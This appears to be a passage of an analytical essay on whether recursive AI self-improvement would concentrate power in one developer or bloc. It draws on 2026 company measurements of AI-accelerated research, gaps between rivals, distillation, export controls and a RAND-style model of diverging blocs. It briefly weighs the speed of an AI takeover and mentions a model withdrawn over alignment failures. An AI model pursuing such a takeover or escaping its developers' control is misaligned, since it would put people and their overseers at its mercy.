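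Training time is a separate obstacle. If each new generation has to train for months before it can help design the next, each cycle will take at least that long. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still allow ten times as much useful training. Developers can also improve a finished model's tools or give it a little extra training, which takes much less time. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

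### Three explosions, and who would own them

Even if software research alone cannot keep accelerating, the loop could still work if it included hardware. Forethought distinguishes three loops, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, or, with robots, builds more chip factories. Each loop takes longer than the last. Developers can train a model in months, but a chipmaker needs many months to fit new technology into its factories and print new chips, and years to build a factory. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, since the work takes place on computers and AI companies already own the records of it. Much of the knowledge of chip design is held at other companies, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices, so AI developers have less to train on.

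The software loop would therefore run alone at first, and the other two would join it later. Forethought calls the three possible results a software explosion, an AI-technology explosion and a full-stack explosion. It gives rough odds of acceleration, assuming that AI has fully automated the work and that neither regulation nor war interferes.

| Explosion | What AI has to improve | Chance of acceleration | Who would probably hold power |
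|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software only | About 50% | The owners of the leading AI software and the chips it runs on, most likely in the United States |
| AI-technology | Software and chip designs | About 75% | The same owners, and chip and equipment companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | Software, chip designs and chip production | About 90% | Owners across a broad industrial base, possibly including China and the Gulf states |

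The odds rise down the table because robots that build more robots can double their output without new ideas, as long as materials do not run out. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate.

More people would share control over an acceleration that depended on hardware than over one that depended only on software. A company that improved its own software would need nothing new from suppliers while its advantage was growing, so a software explosion is the kind most likely to produce local growth. If *r* for software turns out to be below 1, AI progress could accelerate only through the chip supply chain, where dozens of companies in different countries each make something the others need. Those companies would then have time and bargaining power, although a country with enough of the industrial base might still outgrow the rest.

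The three explosions could also happen one after another. Forethought thinks it fairly plausible that software efficiency rises about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows, and that acceleration through hardware comes later. A company that had benefited greatly from the early software gains would still need chipmakers for the next stage.

### What the companies measured in 2026

Developers now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own AI research, and each company measures something different. Anthropic estimates that in August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development and took part in some way in more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic had its own models rate the work, which people still supervised.

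If the 26 percent were the weight *s* in the formula for shared research, growth would sustain its own acceleration only if *r* were about 3.8 or more, close to the top of Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. This comparison is rough, because the tasks Claude leads may be the easier ones. Progress can speed up while the machines' share keeps rising, whatever *r* is, so the speed-up measured so far cannot show whether progress would keep accelerating once machines did everything.

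METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, comparing test scores for released and unreleased models and interviewing staff. Since October 2025, the models' scores on a broad index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speed-up, and it tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted.

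Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and is 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. The tests cover tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI to learn, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

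Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). One would expect this gap if experiments, reviews or decisions were holding the staff back. METR found no major obstacle likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

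OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of assigned research tasks that the company's agents finish alone. From March to October, that share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may have changed their choices as the models improved, so the rising success rate could mean that the agents got better or that people learned which tasks to give them.

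OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind its latest models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a few pretraining researchers had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

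The effect on results looks smaller at OpenAI than at Anthropic. On OpenAI's version of Epoch's index of AI abilities, progress has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17 percent faster. The two periods overlap and the versions of the index may differ, so the true change could be larger.

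Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes, and the company's own index of abilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. He may have had newer models in mind, or been counting any help from AI, however small its effect on the overall rate. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements.

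These differences between companies matter for whether growth stays distributed. If Anthropic's research really runs at twice its old pace and Google's does not, the loop is already working better for Anthropic than for Google. But the companies use different tests and starting dates, so the figures are not yet enough to establish this.

They also leave open how much of the gain depends on computing power. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, fewer than outsiders had usually assumed. This supports the idea that software can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing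 power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic may have found those algorithms by running enormous numbers of experiments. METR's finding about computing power concerned training, so it does not settle the question.

OpenAI's agents need chips that could otherwise run experiments. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. The company asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers already find it slightly easier to lose a tenth of their team than a tenth of its computing power.

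## Whether rivals keep catching up with the leader

A company whose AI speeds up its own research will not pull far ahead if rivals can copy each improvement soon after it appears. In 2013, Yudkowsky described two extreme cases, isolated projects and projects that trade improvements, along with longer lists of conditions for local and global growth. He warned that the conditions need not occur together, so the world can meet some from each list.

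### Yudkowsky's two lists

Growth is more likely to be concentrated in one project if the first system to improve itself relies on a basic discovery that no other project has, if it can spread onto more and more hardware and still pursue one goal, and if its abilities rise sharply late in its development. Growth is more likely to be spread across many projects if large systems have to split into parts with goals of their own, and if leaders leave laggards alone instead of absorbing them the way strong countries used to conquer weak ones.

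The conditions in the table concern exchange between projects, and they are easier to check.

| | Favours local growth | Favours global growth | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publishing** | Leading projects publish little | Most research is public | The leading American companies keep most training methods secret, while several Chinese ones release their models |
| **Sharing improvements** | Designs differ too much to exchange anything | Systems can trade code and methods freely | Designs are similar, and rivals can learn from one another's outputs |
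| **Number of projects** | A few | Very many | A few at the frontier and more close behind |
| **Selling or hoarding** | An innovation is worth most to its owner | Selling an innovation pays better | Companies sell the use of their models and keep the methods |

The largest American developers once published most of their methods. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and the training method, and gave competition as one reason. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how its models' pretraining perplexity had improved over time in November 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. Rivals can use the trend to judge how fast OpenAI is improving, but they can't learn its methods from it.

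Secrets still leak, because staff move between companies and a working product shows every rival that the thing can be done. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid most of what the model wrote while reasoning. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and an account of how it was trained. Secrets can also leak through bugging or hacking. In October 2026 OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug, as Zvi reported in *AI #190*. Later that month security testers got into Anthropic's internal chat through flaws in other companies' software, according to Zvi's *AI #192*.

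On the second condition, Yudkowsky expected AI systems to find it easier to download a large dataset and relearn its lessons than to trade pieces of thought directly, and he counted this as a reason to expect local growth. He was right that developers do not splice part of one company's model into another's. But relearning has turned out to be fairly cheap, and a rival's answers can serve as the dataset. The general designs and many training tricks also carry over easily. By 2013, Yudkowsky had moved a little toward the global scenario, because programmers who shared their chess programs openly had made faster progress. That evidence and Hanson's argument that AI designs would converge persuaded him that the scenario was "not completely unthinkable".

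Few projects are at the very front, far fewer than the "many, many" in Yudkowsky's global scenario. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have traded the lead in 2026, and Meta released a model in October with excellent scores on some tests. In 2024 American organisations produced forty notable models, Chinese ones fifteen and European ones three, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations in *The AI Balance of Power*. Still, two close rivals may be enough to prevent hoarding, because each can sell what the other withholds.

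Yudkowsky compared selling an innovation to Stephen King selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and spending the proceeds on other people's books, which gets him more than keeping the novel to himself would. AI companies do something similar. Anthropic's revenue was 16.8 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi, and such revenue pays for the next model's chips. But customers buy only the use of a model, and the company keeps its methods for building it. Yudkowsky also thought that nobody would sell a discovery strong enough to take over the world quickly, since no buyer could offer as much as the discovery itself would bring. Heavy AI sales are therefore some evidence that no company believes it has such a discovery yet.

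Selling access to a model spreads ability, even when the developer keeps its method secret. In 2026 Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a separate pair of professors in California submitted papers on the same day proving the same result in quantum cryptography. Both papers credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released, according to Scientific American.

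### The gaps in months

| Gap | Rough size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between the leading developers | About a month or less | Test scores in October and November 2026 |
| Between closed and open-weight models | About 3 months | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Between the United States and China | About 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, for 2023 to 2025 |
| Between unreleased and released models | About 2 to 7 months | Two OpenAI models |

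In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index of many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, two weeks after Google's previous model. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that by mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by three points on that index and tied it on Epoch's. When first place changes this often, the leader is probably ahead by no more than the time between the companies' releases.

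The figures for open-weight and Chinese models are about a year old, and they cover different periods, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. In 2024, Epoch used a different method and estimated that open models were about a year behind. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between countries is now largely the same as the gap between open and closed models.

The last row rests on two cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. According to Zvi's *AI #188*, the company withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra around the beginning of October 2026 because of alignment failures (it did not reliably behave as intended). GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later. During such delays, the developer can have a capability that nobody can buy yet.

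That delay adds to the other gaps. A Chinese company seven months behind the best American model on sale may be nine months behind the best one that exists. But competitors also have unreleased models, and there is little public evidence about how those compare.

### Training on a rival's answers

A customer can use a model to train a competing one. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected a Google model's worked answers to 1,000 questions and trained an Alibaba model on them for 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics problems.

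The 26 minutes came on top of Alibaba's pretraining, which had cost vastly more. Distillation can make a model with a weak base look more capable than it is. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers, and human judges at first rated the results as close to ChatGPT. But tests of factual knowledge and programming showed that most of the gap remained, because the models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style.

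American developers forbid distillation by competitors and try to block it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In October OpenAI fixed a flaw in its API after what Zvi called massive fraudulent distillation.

A follower can distil only the models a leader has put on sale, so distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It also gives leaders a reason to hold back their best models or hide their models' reasoning. Both protect the lead, but a company that sells less has less money for computing power.

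### Chips and export controls

Computing power is harder to copy than a method. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent, according to Segal. China could make up for this fivefold shortage with software five times as efficient. Algorithms improve about sixfold a year on average, so that would take roughly eleven months. The comparison is crude, because no company uses a whole country's chips, but it suggests that unequal computing power alone could explain a lag of several months.

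The need for money also limits the number of competitors within countries. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the US government planned about $3.3 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal 2025. Segal thinks middle powers such as Japan, India and the European Union may never catch up if model development stays this expensive and AI can improve itself.

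The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on shipping those chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Chinese companies could still rent computing power in data centres abroad. In October 2026 Zvi, in *AI #189*, asked why the US government was letting the Chinese company Tencent lease 100,000 chips. Since November 19 the United States has required licences for chips used to rent significant computing power to Chinese companies from abroad.

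Export controls do little to stop a company from reading a paper or distilling a model, since both take few chips. They restrict pretraining, experiments and the number of customers a company can serve. A Chinese developer may therefore match an American model within months but run far fewer copies of its own. Controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, so a restriction that widens the gap for several years could narrow it later.

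### One hypothesis refuted twice

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is a rare chance to compare two companies' unreleased models on the same problem.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver is given a list of conditions, each joining up to three yes-or-no variables with "or", and has to find a setting of the variables that meets them all. With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings to try. Better methods skip most of them, but the work still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant *ε* above zero, no method solves every such puzzle in fewer than about 2<sup>*εn*</sup> steps.

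The two AI models found methods with the same bound, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The number of steps is

2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

where *O* hides a constant factor. The quantity that multiplies *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *ε* can hold. Both methods also count all the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

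OpenAI and Anthropic both date the discovery to October 16. OpenAI had its proof checked by computer the next day, and an internal Claude model found Anthropic's core algorithm without human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). OpenAI then gave three outside scientists ten days to make its proof easier to read. Anthropic announced its result a few hours after OpenAI did. Impagliazzo, one of the scientists OpenAI had asked to assess the proof, said the coincidence completely shocked him, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

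Two companies disproved a 27-year-old hypothesis on the same day, so neither had a meaningful lead on this problem. Most likely, both had recently developed similar models capable of disproving it and were trying them on famous problems. Hanson would expect such near-ties if progress comes from many small, shared steps.

One tie is weak evidence about the general gap, though, because people noticed it because it was a tie. About three weeks earlier, according to Zvi, OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, and no rival matched the whole set that week. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, and OpenAI had no proof of its own to announce.

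The published results spread quickly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) appeared before the end of October. For one sparse version of the counting problem, it cuts the size at which Anthropic's method starts to beat older ones from about 2<sup>33858</sup> conditions to 2<sup>420</sup>. In November, Brunner and colleagues showed that many results based on the old hypothesis still hold, in slightly weaker form, under a more cautious one from 1990. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) built on the new counting methods with help from OpenAI's Codex.

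These methods have no commercial value, however, so it is easy for the companies to publish them. Even after the improvement, Anthropic's method for general 3-SAT would outperform older ones only on problems with more than an estimated 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> variables. It is less clear that the companies would publish a discovery that made training ten times cheaper.

The models that found the proofs also remained private. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said that publishing a proof does not give others equal access to the tool that produced it. Impagliazzo added that a human who solves a problem also shares their thinking, which is often worth more than the solution, and that the closest substitute for that thinking would be access to the model. By that standard, two companies and very few other people had the ability.

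### When a lead compounds

A simple equation separates the forces at work. Let *G* be the gap between the leader and a follower, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their capabilities, so that *G* = 0 means they are equal and *G* = 0.69 means the leader is twice as capable. Then

d*G*/d*t* = (*φ* − *δ*)*G*

where *φ* is how much a lead speeds up the leader and *δ* is how fast rivals copy. The solution is *G*(*t*) = *G*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>(*φ* − *δ*)*t*</sup>, so the gap halves or doubles every 0.69/|*φ* − *δ*| years.

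Suppose *δ* is 1 a year. If *φ* is 0.5, the gap halves in about 1.4 years, so a leader that was twice as capable as its rival is then about 1.4 times as capable. If *φ* is 1.5, the gap doubles in the same time, so the same leader is four times as capable after 1.4 years and sixteen times after 2.8. A modest change in either number can therefore determine whether the result is convergence or runaway growth.

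Many real leads neither close nor keep growing. A leader with more money or chips may add a fixed amount *a* to its lead every year, whatever the lead's size. The equation becomes d*G*/d*t* = *a* + (*φ* − *δ*)*G*, and if *δ* is larger than *φ*, the gap settles at *a*/(*δ* − *φ*). With *a* = 0.25 and *δ* − *φ* = 0.5, it settles at 0.5, which makes the leader about 1.65 times as capable as the follower for as long as its advantage in money or chips lasts. The Chinese lag has stayed between 4 and 14 months since 2023, which looks more like a steady gap than one that is closing or growing without limit.

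The same reasoning gives a rough value for the speed of copying. If a follower progresses only by copying, a steady lag of *T* years implies that *δ* − *φ* is 1/*T*. A seven-month lag gives about 1.7 per year, so a lead would halve in about five months if the frontier stopped advancing. Chinese companies also do original research, so slower copying would explain the same lag. If they could make half of their progress without copying, the halving time would be nearly ten months.

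*φ* is harder to estimate because it counts only the speed that comes from being ahead. If AI doubled the pace of research at every company, *φ* would be zero, because no company would gain on another. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic therefore counts only to the extent that rivals lack one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the more capable Mythos two months after that. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd asked whether Anthropic was driving an acceleration after these releases, and thought it too early to tell.

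Hanson's main criticism of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* concerns how fast the rest of the world improves. Bostrom drew a graph in which one project's ability climbs past two horizontal lines, which represent the abilities of a single human with today's tools and of humanity as a whole. Hanson objected that the lines should not be flat, because everyone else is also improving software and selling the improvements to one another. Better software may well help people write better software, but if this feedback works almost as strongly outside the project as inside it, the project gains little on the world. Isolation also deprives the project of the revenue and outside innovations it would need to grow. Hanson compared Bostrom's picture to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and imagines a single blacksmith forging it.

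Bostrom's lines are flat because he defined both by the present day, so that readers could measure the climb. How much this matters depends on speed. If the world's AI software becomes six times more efficient each year, it improves by only about 3.5 percent in a week, which is small enough to ignore for a takeover within days. Over a year, the world's progress is far too large to leave out. Bostrom thought a takeoff was more likely to last minutes to days, or months to years, than decades. Hanson's objection is much stronger against a takeoff of months to years than against one of minutes to days.

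### The RAND model

Sytsma's model of two rival blocs extends the gap equation to several gaps that feed one another, in order to find out when a head start becomes a decisive economic advantage. Each variable is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Technology quality *x* is how good the AI is, deployment *z* is how widely the economy uses it, and hardware *h* is the capacity to run it. Income *y* follows from these. Once the initial head start has faded, the equations are

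d*x*/d*t* = *λ<sub>x</sub>x* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *λ<sub>z</sub>z* + *ρx* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = *λ<sub>h</sub>h* + *μy*

Each *λ* corresponds to *φ* − *δ* for its own gap. At *λ<sub>x</sub>* = −0.14, for example, a lead in technology halves every five years. The other terms connect the gaps. *β* is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, *ρ* is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and *μ* is how strongly extra income adds to hardware. *τ* reduces deployment when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run.

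The connections can make a lead grow even if every gap would close by itself, an effect Sytsma calls a flywheel. If *x* and *z* each have a *λ* of −0.2, either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. The pair diverges if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *λ<sub>x</sub>* × *λ<sub>z</sub>*, which is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the two gaps eventually grow together by about 10 percent a year.

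The model has four cases, depending on whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment follows productivity.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment adjusts quickly** | The technology and deployment gaps decide the outcome, and a lead soon becomes income | The lead grows if income buys hardware fast enough to ease the shortage |
| **Investment adjusts slowly** | The same conditions decide the outcome, but income gaps open later | Income, hardware, use and learning reinforce one another with delays |

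Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but it can later protect the leader, who can afford more chips than the follower. Slow investment delays divergence between them but does not by itself prevent it.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with values drawn evenly from wide ranges and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead eventually closed in about 21 percent of them. It kept growing in the rest, and in about half of all runs the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. A longer head start hardly changed how often the blocs diverged, but it made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one.

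| What drove the hundredfold gap | Runs |
|---|---|
| Technology that improves itself (*λ<sub>x</sub>* above zero) | 1,942 |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 |
| The flywheel of use and learning | 2 |

These counts reflect the chosen ranges as much as the world. Sytsma let *λ<sub>x</sub>* vary evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five runs in eight, a lead in technology was self-reinforcing by assumption. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others.

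The upper limit of 0.50 depends on how much of the leader's speed-up rivals can copy, which is the point in dispute. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software, then assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying. If rivals copied all of it, there would be no self-reinforcing gap. The lower limit of −0.30 may also be too cautious. It implies that a technology lead takes more than two years to halve, whereas the recent record of AI models suggests five to ten months. *λ<sub>x</sub>* describes a whole economy's technology, which spreads more slowly than a model, so the true figure could lie in between.

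Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Under full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. Under ecosystem containment, it limits how widely the leader can sell AI in other countries. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

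| Policy and strength | Technology improves itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak to strong | 0.3 to 0.8% | 10 to 19% |

The difference follows from the equations. Medium denial lowers *λ<sub>x</sub>* by 0.04, so if *λ<sub>x</sub>* was 0.30, it falls only to 0.26 and the gap keeps growing. A lead that depends on the other loops can stop growing when a policy weakens several of them a little. The right-hand column comes from only about 80 runs, so small differences in it mean little.

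Earlier action helped more when technology was improving itself. Strong denial that began early prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps, and that share fell quickly as the leader's income pulled away. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but his figures support this less well for the slower kind of lead. There, strong denial worked almost as well after a delay, while weak denial failed more often than not even at a fivefold gap.

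The model assumes machines fully replace human labour. A bloc's effective labour is human work plus machine work, and each machine is worth between 1 and 16 workers. Suppose the people in each bloc do 1 unit of work, the follower's machines do 10 and the leader's do 100. The leader then has 101 units of effective labour and the follower has 11, a ratio of about nine to one.

Sytsma also models people and machines as imperfect substitutes and finds that this need not prevent a decisive advantage, because imperfect substitution matters less once machines do most of the work. That holds only if the elasticity of substitution *σ* is above 1. At *σ* = 0.5, effective labour in the same example is 0.91 for the follower and 0.99 for the leader, a lead of only 9 percent. The lead is small because the tasks that machines cannot do limit both blocs, and each bloc has the same number of people doing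 them.

Sytsma also leaves out trade between the blocs, apart from capital flows. A follower in the model cannot buy AI services from the leader, although most countries now get their best AI that way. Buying them would raise the follower's output, but it could also weaken its incentive to build its own systems, and the leader could cut off the supply.
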